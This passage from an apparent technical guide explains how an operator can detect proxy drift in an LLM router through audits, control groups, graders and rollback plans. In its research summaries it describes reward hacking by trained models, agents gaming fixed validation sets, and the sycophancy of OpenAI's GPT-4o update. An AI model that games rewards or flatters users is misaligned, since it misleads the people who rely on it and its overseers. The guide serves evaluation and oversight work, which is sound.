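In this example, the update harmed only the hard fifth of the traffic. In a sample drawn from all requests, the 30-point fall is diluted to 6 points, and four-fifths of the sample is simple requests that the update didn't affect. An operator who graded only hard requests would miss a fault in the simple ones, but she can grade a fixed number from each segment and weight the results by the segments' shares of traffic. Grading 200 simple and 200 hard requests, rather than 400 drawn from all traffic, lowers the standard error for hard requests, the segment most at risk, from 4.0 points to 2.5. It raises the standard error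 of overall correctness only from 1.28 points to 1.33. She should still draw some requests from all traffic, because the next failure may be in a segment that nobody has defined.

The comparison that requires the least grading uses only requests that the old and new policies would route differently. An update can't change correctness on other requests, unless it changes which requests users make. Graders can learn whether the update is an improvement by checking both models' answers to a few dozen of the rerouted requests, and the operator can judge how much it matters from the number of rerouted requests.

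These sample sizes assume that graders catch every error. If they miss a third of the errors on hard requests, the two models appear to be 90 and 70 percent correct, and each group needs 59 grades instead of 33.

### Random routes and a frozen control group

Once all the hard requests go to the fast model, an audit of current traffic can't show how the slow model would have answered them. To find out, the operator can pick 1 percent of requests and choose the model for each by coin toss. In the example, that is 1,000 requests a week, including about 100 hard ones for each model, well above the 33 needed for the comparison.

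The operator can also use the random requests to test the proxy, by checking whether the model with the higher satisfaction score gets better grades. In the example, that model does not get better grades on hard requests.

The coin toss sends some users' requests to the worse model. As long as the normal policy still sends hard requests to the slow model, this causes about 30 extra errors a week, on top of the usual 7,000. It also makes about 400 people with simple requests wait for the slow model. Requests where an error could be dangerous should be exempt from the coin toss. If engineers also want to train on random requests, they can train on half and keep the rest for measurement.

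Neither measure shows whether users have stopped asking hard questions. To find out, the operator needs a *frozen control group*, the users she keeps on the old router. Collis describes a similar design in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Platforms such as Facebook run thousands of experiments a day and keep a holdout group out of all of them to measure the experiments' cumulative longer-term effect.

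A frozen group has to be larger than an audit sample because people vary widely in how much they use an assistant. Suppose users ask an average of 2 hard questions a week, with a standard deviation of 4. To detect a 5 percent fall in one week, the frozen group needs about 12,600 people, even if the tuned group is so large that its average is almost exact. At that rate, the assistant in the example, with 20,000 hard requests a week, would have only 10,000 users. With 1,000 of them frozen, the operator could detect a fall of about 19 percent in one week, which is enough to catch the loss of half the hard questions but not the early stages of the decline.

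The frozen group should keep the old routing rule, but both groups should receive the same model updates. Otherwise an improved fast model will look like an improved router. New users should also be assigned to the two groups at random, or the frozen group will gradually come to contain only long-standing customers. If the tuned router raises correctness by 2 percentage points, the 1,000 users in the frozen group will miss out on about 200 correct answers a week.

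### Google's experiments on advertising load

People can take months to change their habits, so a change to a system may eventually have the opposite of its initial effect. Suppose a search page with more advertisements earns 8 percent more at first, but users gradually become 12 percent less likely to click. Revenue ends up about 5 percent below where it started. Google's search advertising group studied this kind of learning, which it calls ads blindness when users become less willing to click and ads sightedness when they become more willing.

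Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why running an ordinary A/B test for longer doesn't isolate the slow change in users' habits. The immediate effect of showing more ads also varies over the months, with the season and with other updates to the system. This variation can be larger than the change in habits, and they found it basically impossible to correct for with a statistical model.

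One solution is to add a *post-period* after the experiment, during which both groups see the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw earlier. However, the result arrives only after a treatment period that can last several months.

To follow the change as it happened, Google ran a second experiment alongside the main one. The main experiment showed the new ads to the same browsers every day, identified by their cookies. The second picked different browsers each day from a large pool that otherwise saw the old ads. Each day, both groups saw the new ads, but only the first group was used to them, so the difference between the groups measured what users had learned so far. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially.

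The effects on smartphones were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited, and they call the belief that more ads mean more money "misguided when taking the long view". Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the learning to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. These are Google's accounts of its own product, and mobile search was changing in other ways during those two years. The post-period comparison is better evidence than the later business results, because random assignment rules out those other changes as explanations.

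A router's operator can copy the design by giving one group of users a frozen router and another a tuned router for three months, then giving both groups the same router for two weeks. If people from the tuned group still ask fewer hard questions, they have learned not to rely on the assistant.

### Delayed outcomes and surveys

Such reversals seem to be rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants did not consider reversals a common problem, and they thought the published literature exaggerates them because they make interesting stories. In 200 Netflix experiments, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect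 later became significant in the opposite direction.

The exceptions are more worrying for routers, because participants thought reversals were more common in three areas, including changes to signals of content quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality rules, such as those against clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but up after three months. A router that sends hard questions to a worse model also lowers quality, so its first month of usage data could mislead in the same way.

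Agreement between results at two weeks and two months also doesn't show that either measure tracks the goal. The platforms were comparing early and late business outcomes, such as daily use, and users who never discover an error may keep using a system for years. A delayed outcome is most useful when it records the result of the task, such as whether a programmer had to undo the edit within 30 days.

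The operator also has to run each test long enough for the effect to develop. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect of a ranking change on a social network's daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a two-week test captures little more than a quarter of it and a three-month test captures seven-eighths.

Using early signals to predict delayed outcomes is risky. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) shows this with data from a 64,000-customer experiment on an email campaign. One method assumed that early signals captured the campaign's whole effect on purchases. Its estimate was off by about 25 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7 percent of the time. A diagnostic test for this problem detected it in 11 percent of trials.

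Chen recommends a method called PPI++, which uses the early signal but corrects it with a random sample of true outcomes. The same method works for an audit, with grades as the true outcomes and user satisfaction as the cheap signal. For one model's share of correct answers, the estimate is

$$\hat{c} = \bar{Y}_{\text{graded}} + \lambda\,(\bar{P}_{\text{all}} - \bar{P}_{\text{graded}}),$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average grade, $\bar{P}$ is the average of the cheap signal, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the signal gets. Suppose graders find 60 percent of 200 answers correct. Users were satisfied with 93 percent of those answers but only 91 percent of all answers, so the sample was slightly too favourable. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the estimate drops to 58.8 percent.

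At best, the method reduces the number of grades needed by roughly the squared correlation between the feedback signal and the grades. If users in the fast-and-slow example complain only about real errors, the reduction is at most about 79 percent for the fast model's answers to simple requests and 12 percent for its answers to hard ones. Feedback therefore does little to reduce grading where users miss most errors, which is where the operator most needs grades.

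PPI++ also requires that the true outcomes come from a random sample. The customers who joined an experiment first are not a random sample if the experiment's effect changes over time, and Chen found that the method fails in that case. The method also needs a large enough number of events. In a test with rare purchases, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 85 percent of the time.

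Surveys can measure results that never appear in the logs. The operator can ask a random sample of users, a week after they receive an answer, whether it turned out to be right, which gives them time to find out. Low response rates are the main problem. If 200 of 2,000 people reply and 180 of them say the answer was right, the share of all 2,000 who would say so could be anywhere from 9 to 99 percent. The operator could narrow that range by paying a random subset of the nonrespondents to reply. Users who never learn that an answer was wrong will still report that it was right.

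| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit sample | Errors that users don't notice | Questions people no longer ask | Graders' time |
| Random routing, with grades | A rejected model that is better, or a proxy that ranks models wrongly | Slow changes in habits | Worse answers for a few users |
| Frozen control group | The cumulative effect of all updates, including lost use | Small changes, unless the group is large | Missed improvements for its members |
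| Delayed outcomes | Errors that surface late, and learned habits | Errors that never surface | Months of waiting |
| Survey | Results outside the logs, and regret | Errors users never discover, and the views of people who don't reply | Interruptions, and payments to reluctant users |

### How a held-out set wears out

Operators often grade a set of requests once and then use it to test every proposed update. Suppose a useless change has a 5 percent chance of passing this test. If an operator tests twenty such changes and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent.

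Picking the best of several candidates has a similar effect. Suppose twenty routers are all 90 percent accurate, and the operator scores each on 500 items. Each score has a standard error of 1.34 points, and the highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore look, on average, about 2.5 points better than it is. The exaggeration would be smaller if the routers made many of the same mistakes, because their scores would be more similar.

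The problem gets worse when each round of candidates builds on the last winner, because the winners increasingly fit the quirks of those 500 items. Grading a fresh random sample for each decision avoids this. A router receives new requests every week, so the only obstacle is the cost of grading them.

If an operator has to reuse a holdout set, she can limit how much each test reveals about it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm for this called Thresholdout. It uses a training set that engineers can examine freely and a holdout set that only the algorithm can read. The operator chooses a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. In the steps below, "noise" means a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero, and the scale in brackets sets its typical size.

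1. Add noise (scale $2\sigma$) to $T$ to get a working threshold $\hat{T}$.
2. When an engineer submits a candidate, stop if the budget is below 1. Otherwise, compute the candidate's average score on each set.
3. Draw fresh noise (scale $4\sigma$) and add it to $\hat{T}$. Check whether the difference between the two scores, ignoring its sign, exceeds the result.
4. If it doesn't, report the training score. The engineer learns only that the two scores are close.
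5. If it does, report the holdout score plus noise (scale $\sigma$), reduce the budget by 1, and draw a new working threshold as in step 1.
6. Return to step 2 for the next candidate.

With a threshold of 4 points, a router that scores 94 percent on the training set and 93 on the holdout would normally be reported as 94. One that scores 97 and 90 would normally be reported as about 90 and use up one unit of the budget. The noise limits how much any single holdout item influences the answers, so engineers can't gradually learn the set's peculiarities.

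Dwork and colleagues prove that every answer is probably within a chosen error $\tau$ of the truth until the engineers have overfitted the training set $B$ times. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout. But the proof's constants are so large that it requires about 55 million holdout items for 100 candidates, a budget of $B = 10$, an error of 5 points and 95 percent confidence.

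In practice, much looser settings may be enough. In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues gave 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items random labels, so that no classifier could truly exceed 50 percent accuracy. They kept the features that seemed related to the labels in both sets and built a classifier from 500 of them. Its measured accuracy on the reused holdout was over 63 percent. Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, prevented this overfitting, and in a second experiment it still let the procedure find real patterns. These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee that the method would work for a router. The data were artificial, the settings were weaker than the proof requires, and few operators have even 10,000 graded requests to set aside.

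Neither Thresholdout nor fresh samples can correct a mistake that the graders make consistently. If the graders tend to accept confident wrong answers, an operator who keeps choosing updates by their grades will get more of them, however many new requests the graders see. The held-out measure has then become a proxy. A second group of graders with better evidence, such as the outcome of the task, could check for this.

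Wang (2026), in *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent*, describes a warning sign for a system that accepts updates only if they score higher on a fixed validation set. If accepted updates keep gaining on that set but gain nothing on a separate one, the first set has stopped providing useful information. Wang also proves that a guarantee on how quickly the system improves no longer holds if the validation set changes along with the system, but notes that such a system may still improve.

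### Acceptance tests for self-modifying agents

Some AI agents now rewrite their own prompts, tools or code and keep the changes that score higher. They face the same problem as a router that tests an update every week. In 2026, several researchers proposed stricter rules for accepting changes.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tests the current and proposed versions on the same problems. It ignores problems that both get right or both get wrong, and treats each of the others as a bet on the proposed version. The stake starts at 1 and, with the default settings, grows by 50% when only the proposed version is right and shrinks by 50% when only the current one is right. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the problems run out first.

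If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the expected stake never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds even though the test checks the stake after every problem, which would invalidate an ordinary test. With an ordinary test, someone who checked a useless change at ten evenly spaced points and stopped at the first result significant at 5 percent would find a difference about 19 percent of the time.

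A new version that wins eight disagreements in a row passes, since $1.5^8$ is about 25.6. If the fast-and-slow operator wants to move hard requests back to the slow model, and the two models' errors are independent, the slow model wins 82 percent of their disagreements and the test needs about 30 hard requests on average. But the stake tends to grow only if the new version wins more than about 63 percent of disagreements. A change that wins 60 percent is a real improvement, but the test will usually reject it unless the operator sets a smaller bet.

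ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen language models that revised their own instructions. The models kept or rejected changes based on accuracy on 40 problems, and ZayxShawn used 120 separate problems as an audit. A change counted as false if it didn't raise accuracy on the audit. In the planted-fault test, the starting instructions contained a harmful line that the model could remove. The noisy test had no large improvement to find.

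| Test and model size | Rule | Changes accepted per run | Share false | Change in audited accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fault, 1.5 billion parameters | Keep any higher score | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points |
| | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 points |
| Planted fault, 3 billion | Keep any higher score | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points |
| | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 points |
| Noisy scores, 0.5 billion | Keep any higher score | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points |
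| | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| Noisy scores, 3 billion | Keep any higher score | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |
| | PACE | 0.0 | – | 0 |

The results clearly show that keeping every change that raises the score leads to many pointless changes, but they are weaker evidence that those changes do harm. In the noisy test, the 3-billion-parameter model accepted about 13 false changes per run and lost no accuracy. ZayxShawn, who ran each test only three to five times, says the 20-point gap between the rules in the same model's planted-fault test is within the variation between runs.

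An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE in these comparisons, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring real evidence before accepting a change. When the planted fault was milder, PACE gained 14 points of accuracy and the simple rule gained 18, although 17 percent of the changes the simple rule accepted were harmful.

PACE limits the chance of error for each candidate, not for the whole run, so twenty useless candidates could still produce one false acceptance on average. The proof also doesn't cover how results on the 40 problems influence later proposals, so an operator who reuses a set still needs a separate audit.

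Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove a guarantee that covers a whole run. (A harness is the prompts, code and tools around a language model.) Their rule compares the gain on tasks the agent used to fail with the average change, up or down, on tasks it used to complete. It treats all of that change as loss and accepts an update only if the gain is still larger after allowing for measurement error.

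Suppose an agent fails 7 percent of tasks, and an update fixes enough of them to raise the overall success rate by 3 points. If scores on the other 93 percent change by 2 points on average, those changes could lower the overall rate by at most 1.9 points, leaving a net gain of 1.1. But if each of the three estimates could be off by a point, the guaranteed gain becomes −0.8 points, and the rule rejects the update. As an agent improves, the remaining gains eventually become too small to verify this way. Cai and colleagues also require correct task scores and fresh reference data after each accepted update. Their basic guarantee assumes that users' tasks stay the same, but another version deducts an allowance for drift.

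*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler checks. One component rejects updates that copy answers from the training tasks. Another accepts an update only if it improves results on the current batch of tasks without lowering them on recent batches. A validation set then determines which accepted version to keep, and a separate test set measures the final result. The system beat its competitors on all five benchmarks, but it also includes a new way to diagnose errors, so these results don't show how much the checks helped. Keeping a separate test set is still a good model for a router team, because the data used to choose a version shouldn't also produce the figure reported to management.

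### When the grader is a model

All these tests need grades, and language models can supply them far more cheaply than people can. But a model grader that reads only the conversation is another proxy, since it may accept an agent's polished message confirming a booking that never went through.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) measure the *false-pass rate*, the share of failed attempts that the grader accepts. They consider it more important than overall agreement with the truth, because a false pass can lead to the release of a broken agent, whereas rejecting a good attempt usually leads only to a retry. They calculate it on simulated customer-service tasks in which software checks whether the final database is correct.

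A language model then repeatedly revised the grading instructions to match these known outcomes. The false-pass rate was 11.5 percent with the revised instructions and 17.3 percent with generic ones. This is a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as roughly half as many false passes. The entire difference came from three conversations. If the two sets of instructions were equally good, all three would favour the same set by chance one time in four. Detecting a difference of this size with 80 percent power would require grading about 570 failed attempts with each set of instructions, if the two sets were used on separate samples.

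A grader with a modest average false-pass rate can still mislead an operator if the rate differs between models. Suppose the grader accepts 95 percent of correct answers to hard requests.

| | Slow model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 85% | 55% |
| Answers the grader accepts, if it passes 30% of wrong answers from both | 85% | 66% |
| Answers the grader accepts, if it passes 10% of the slow model's wrong answers and 80% of the fast model's | 82% | 88% |

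In the second row, the grader understates the difference but ranks the models correctly. In the third, it scores the worse model higher, which could happen if the fast model's errors were more fluent. The operator therefore has to measure the false-pass rate separately for each model and segment.

Human checks make this possible. If people grade a random sample of the same answers, the operator can estimate the share $s$ of correct answers that the grader accepts and its false-pass rate $f$. When the grader accepts a share $q$ of all answers, the true share of correct answers is

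$$c = \frac{q - f}{s - f} .$$

For the fast model in the last row, this is $(0.8825 - 0.80)/(0.95 - 0.80)$, or 55 percent. But the denominator is small, so if $q$ is off by 3 points, the result is off by 20 points.

The operator can also use the grading model's verdicts in the PPI++ formula in place of user satisfaction. She might have the grading model grade the answers to 5,000 hard requests and have people grade a random 200 of those answers. If the grading model accepts 30 percent of the fast model's wrong answers, its verdicts reduce the number of human grades needed to evaluate the fast model by up to 46 percent. If it accepts 80 percent, the reduction is only about 5 percent.

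Estimating a false-pass rate of 17 percent with a standard error of 5 points takes about 56 wrong answers. The slow model gets 15 percent of hard requests wrong, so people would have to grade about 370 of its answers to those requests to find that many. Adding answers already known to be wrong reduces the grading, but the estimate is reliable only if they resemble the models' real mistakes.

The operator has to recheck the grader after updates, because the router may have moved traffic towards answers that the grader wrongly accepts. The risk grows if engineers use the grader's verdicts as a reward, because training will then favour whichever model is best at getting wrong answers accepted. People should keep grading a random sample of answers that neither the router nor the grader learns from.

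## Watching the live system and deciding when to roll back

Held-out grades help only if somebody compares them with the proxy in time to act. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its main tests, although some testers thought something was off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. A router's operator can often get an earlier warning, because she can see in the log which requests an update has rerouted. She still needs an audit to determine whether the change is harmful, and a plan for undoing the update.

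### What to put side by side

Each week, the operator should compare the proxy score with the held-out grades and check the share of traffic on each route, counts of specific behaviours, and the worst segment as well as the average. She needs separate figures for the tuned router and the frozen control group.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking how the proxy relates to an independent measure of quality on a fixed reference set, because a rising proxy score alone proves little. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that the gap between the two measures depends on their units, so the operator should report both values. It also notes that a flaw may have been there from the start, in which case the operator might never see the proxy rise while quality falls.

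The correlation between the proxy and the grades usually changes too slowly to give an early warning. In the fast-and-slow example, the correlation between "the user noticed no error" and "the answer was correct" starts at 0.72, is still 0.70 after a tenth of the hard requests have moved, and is 0.59 after all of them have moved.

Even a correct held-out score can hide a failure. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately crude reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The share of test questions it answered correctly fell from 50 to 7 percent. Their measure of the true reward gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the same questions, that measure would have fallen only from 0.10 to 0.03, because the model had also stopped giving most of its wrong answers.

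Counting the properly formatted answers would have made the problem obvious. The share of responses that had one fell from 90 to 11 percent because the model wrote until it reached the length limit, leaving no room for the answer. Cursor's falling edit rate and Meta's "bye" count were also simple measures that made a problem obvious.

Nobody can count every habit, but some are likely to spread sooner than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on a language model's grades and added a bonus for one habit at a time, such as using particular words or praising its own answer. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478 of training. Exploitation generally started later when the habit had been rarer in good answers than in bad ones.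 Six runs are few, but they give some reason to start by counting habits that already accompany good answers, such as length or references.

The worst segment's low score may be due to chance, because one segment always comes last. If all 20 segments are 90 percent correct and graders check 100 answers from each, the worst will typically score about 84 percent. The operator should grade a fresh sample from that segment before acting.

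### Telling drift from other changes

To separate a changed router from changed traffic, the operator can run the same stored requests through last week's policy and this week's. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for a request:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ chooses, such as answering or escalating. For a router, the outcome is the route. New traffic can't affect the result because the stored requests stay the same. *RADE* notes that the statistic doesn't show whether a change is bad, or detect a worse answer when the outcome type is unchanged.

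The following patterns suggest where to look first, although two causes can occur together.

| Proxy score | Held-out grades | Routes for stored requests | Frozen group | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Level or falling | Change | Steady | Proxy drift |
| Rises | Rising | Change | Steady | A real improvement |
| Falls | Falling | Change | Steady | An ordinary bad update |
| Moves either way | May move too | Same | Moves the same way | Changed traffic |
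| Jumps suddenly | Steady | Same | Usually jumps too | Logging fault |
| Steady or falling | Falling on one route | Same | Falls on that route too | One model has got worse |

If the thumbs-down button stops sending clicks, measured satisfaction jumps within minutes in both groups, while graders see no difference. A drop in thumbs-down clicks per 1,000 requests would confirm the fault. A fault in only the new router's logging would leave the frozen group's score steady and look more like drift, so the operator should check the number of rows and missing values before interpreting a score.

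A change in the model itself, the last row of the table, is easy to confuse with bad routing. To tell them apart, Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, propose running a small share of requests through several models and grading all the answers. If the slow model's accuracy on similar hard requests has dropped from 85 to 70 percent, the model has changed, regardless of what the router did. Users need to see only one of the answers, so the test poses no risk to them. The method worked in a simulation, but with 28 percent of requests audited, far more than most operators could afford to have people grade.

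A router can sometimes adjust without human intervention when a model gets worse. In a test in *ParetoBandit* (2026), one model's reward dropped by about 18 percent while its price and availability stayed normal. The router cut that model's share of traffic from 71 to 50 percent. It could do this only because the drop in quality lowered the reward, and errors that users miss would not lower it.

### Ten weeks of the fast-and-slow router

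With a 90 percent floor on hard requests, each weekly update moves a tenth of them to the fast model, and the figures change gradually:

| Updates so far | Satisfaction | Correct answers | Slow model's share of traffic | Extra errors since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.20% | 93.0% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 94.28% | 92.4% | 18% | 600 |
| 2 | 94.36% | 91.8% | 16% | 1,800 |
| 5 | 94.60% | 90.0% | 10% | 9,000 |
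| 10 | 95.00% | 87.0% | 0% | 33,000 |

Satisfaction rises by 0.08 points a week, which is about the size of the chance variation between two weeks, and even a much larger rise wouldn't worry anyone. Correctness falls by 0.6 points a week, but an audit of 200 answers drawn from all traffic has a standard error of 1.8 points. The audit wouldn't have a 50% chance of detecting the decline until week six, after 12,600 extra errors.

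The slow model's share of requests falls from 20 to 18 percent in the first week. With 100,000 requests, the sampling error of that share is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/100{,}000}$, or about 0.13 points, so the fall is roughly 16 times as large. Real traffic varies more, since people may ask more hard questions on weekdays or during exams. The operator can avoid most of that variation by tracking the slow model's share of hard requests alone, which falls from 100 to 90 percent, but she needs a definition of "hard" that doesn't change when the router retrains.

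She also has to choose how large a change should raise an alarm. If she tracks 50 independent figures and investigates any that moves by at least two standard errors, she can expect more than two false alarms a week. If she raises the threshold to three standard errors, she can expect about one every seven weeks.

The alarm shows only that the routing has changed. The slow model's share would also fall if the fast model had improved and the router were sensibly sparing people the wait. Wang and colleagues make a similar point in their survey of flawed rewards, noting that a policy's distance from its starting point does not show the direction of the change.

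The operator therefore pauses further updates and has graders compare both models' answers to a few dozen of the 2,000 requests that moved. This comparison should reveal that the fast model is less accurate. If she restores the old router two weeks after the first update, the mistake will have caused 1,200 extra errors instead of 33,000. If the graders instead found the two models equally accurate, she would keep the update.

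### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company, which had many more tests than most router teams, released a harmful update. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, engineers typically tested many small changes separately and then combined them. The April 2025 version included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

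Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs data probably made the problem worse. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's account gives no figures for the separate effects, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the thumbs reward.

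Before release, OpenAI's tests on stored prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

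OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, to reduce the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

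The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it counted thumbs up and thumbs down, the same ratings the update had been trained to improve. A model that earns approval by flattering people will do well in such a test. The test also measured side-by-side preferences and usage, but people who enjoy flattery may well prefer the flattering model and use it more. A test independent of user approval would have checked whether the model agreed with users who were wrong.

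Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known check would have caught if deployed. The GPT-4o case looks like the second kind. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

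OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to that process and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, improve its stored tests and A/B experiments, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec. It planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. It had not done this in April because it expected the update to be minor.

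OpenAI published these plans a week after the release, so they don't show whether the company carried them out or whether they worked. Sycophancy test results for later updates would be some evidence. A launch that OpenAI stopped because testers objected, despite good user ratings, would be better evidence, since a company can run a new test and still overrule the result. OpenAI also doesn't say in its account who would decide to stop a launch.

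### Setting limits and deciding who can block an update

An operator should set limits before she sees an update's results, because a bad number is easy to explain away when the launch date is close. For the fast-and-slow router, she might write:

- Pause updates if the slow model's share of hard requests moves by more than 5 points in a week, until graders have checked the moved requests.
- Roll back if the new route gives at least 10 points fewer correct answers to those requests.
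- Roll back if correctness on hard requests falls below 80 percent.
- Stop retraining if the number of feedback events per 1,000 requests changes by more than a fifth.

With 33 answers from each model, the second rule has about a 97 percent chance of catching the harmful change in the example. It would also reject about 13 percent of updates that moved requests between two models, each 85 percent accurate. That is a reasonable trade if rolling back takes little effort, since a mistaken rollback only delays a harmless update.

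Stricter limits make sense where errors do more harm. Bajaj suggests a failure budget that ranges from 1 per 1,000 requests for credit decisions to 100 for experiments, with each critical failure counting three times. In one example, Bajaj says a credit assistant with five weighted failures in 100,000 requests has used 50 percent of its budget, but the correct figure under Bajaj's formula is 5 percent. A more serious weakness is that the budget counts only observed failures, so an operator could stay within it by not checking for failures.

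Any one of several people or checks should be able to stop a release. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes such a rule for agents that rewrite themselves. A rejection at any stage stops the change, and a failed mechanical check overrides a language model's approval. In the paper's experiments, four rounds of changes to the content of the judge's grading instructions brought no progress, so it seems sensible not to release a change on a judge's approval alone.

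The automatic limits, the graders and the hands-on testers could each block a router update. Only someone whose targets don't depend on the proxy should be able to overrule a block, and that person should record the reason. If a tester says an update feels wrong but can't explain why, the team can spend a day comparing the old and new versions on the same requests and try to turn the objection into something graders can count.

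More checks also block more good updates. If five independent checks each wrongly reject 5 percent of good updates, about 23 percent of good updates will fail at least one. This is a reason to use a few checks that catch different faults, and to let a second sample overturn a rejection based on a small first sample.

### Testing an update on a small share of traffic

A *canary release* sends a small part of the traffic to a new version before everyone gets it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5 to 10 percent for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back at once if user satisfaction falls or fewer answers meet the requirements. This catches many ordinary faults, but in the fast-and-slow example satisfaction rises, so the rule would work only if the requirements included correctness.

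The operator can use the same canary to collect answers for grading. Five percent of two days' traffic is about 1,430 requests, and the first update would move about 29 of them. If graders check both models' answers to all 29, they will have almost as many grades as the comparison needs.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a stricter two-stage canary on 13 data streams. The new model first gets 20 percent of the cases. If it isn't clearly worse than the old model, it gets all the cases while the old model keeps predicting in the background for comparison. The new model stays only if it is the correct one in enough of the cases where exactly one of the two models is right.

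When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the penalty for one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved results on 11 of the 13 streams, probably because the canary had delayed useful updates. When the retraining penalty was high, the full system beat three simpler policies on four streams, but only within limited penalty ranges. These tests used correct but delayed labels, so they show that a canary can worsen results when feedback is accurate, but not how much it helps when feedback rewards the wrong choice.

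### Restoring the old state and cleaning the logs

Restoring only the model's weights can leave the fault in place. If the insurer's engineers restore an old escalation classifier but keep the 0.94 threshold that minimises complaints, the assistant will still fail to escalate most doubtful cases.

A saved version should therefore include everything that affects a routing decision or the next round of training:

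- the model's weights, the thresholds and any rules that override them;
- the labels, and the code that turns reactions into rewards;
- the weights in the reward, including any penalty for waiting or cost;
- the versions and prompts of the models on each route;
- the rate of random routing, and the reference policy that limits each update.

Engineers can roll back to the frozen control group's router, which they know works because it is still running. They should practise the switch in advance. OpenAI needed about a day for its full rollback but could change the system prompt sooner. A router's operator can similarly add a temporary rule that sends every hard request to the slow model while engineers restore the rest of the system. The log has to record that rule, like any other override.

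She then has to stop the scheduled retraining. If she restores the old fast-and-slow router but leaves the reward unchanged, the logs will still favour the fast model on hard requests, and what happened over those ten weeks will happen again.

What she does with the logs depends on the cause:

| Cause | Roll back? | When to retrain | What to do with the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy drift | Yes, to a version with good grades | After correcting the reward | Keep the requests, routes and propensities, but recompute the rewards |
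| Logging fault | Yes, if the router has trained on faulty rows | Once the logs are reliable again | Set aside the rows from the affected period |
| Changed traffic | Usually not, since the old router knows less about the new requests | As soon as enough new labels arrive | Keep them, and give recent rows more weight |
| One model has got worse | Only if an update caused it; otherwise reroute that model's traffic | After grading its new answers | Mark which model version produced each row |

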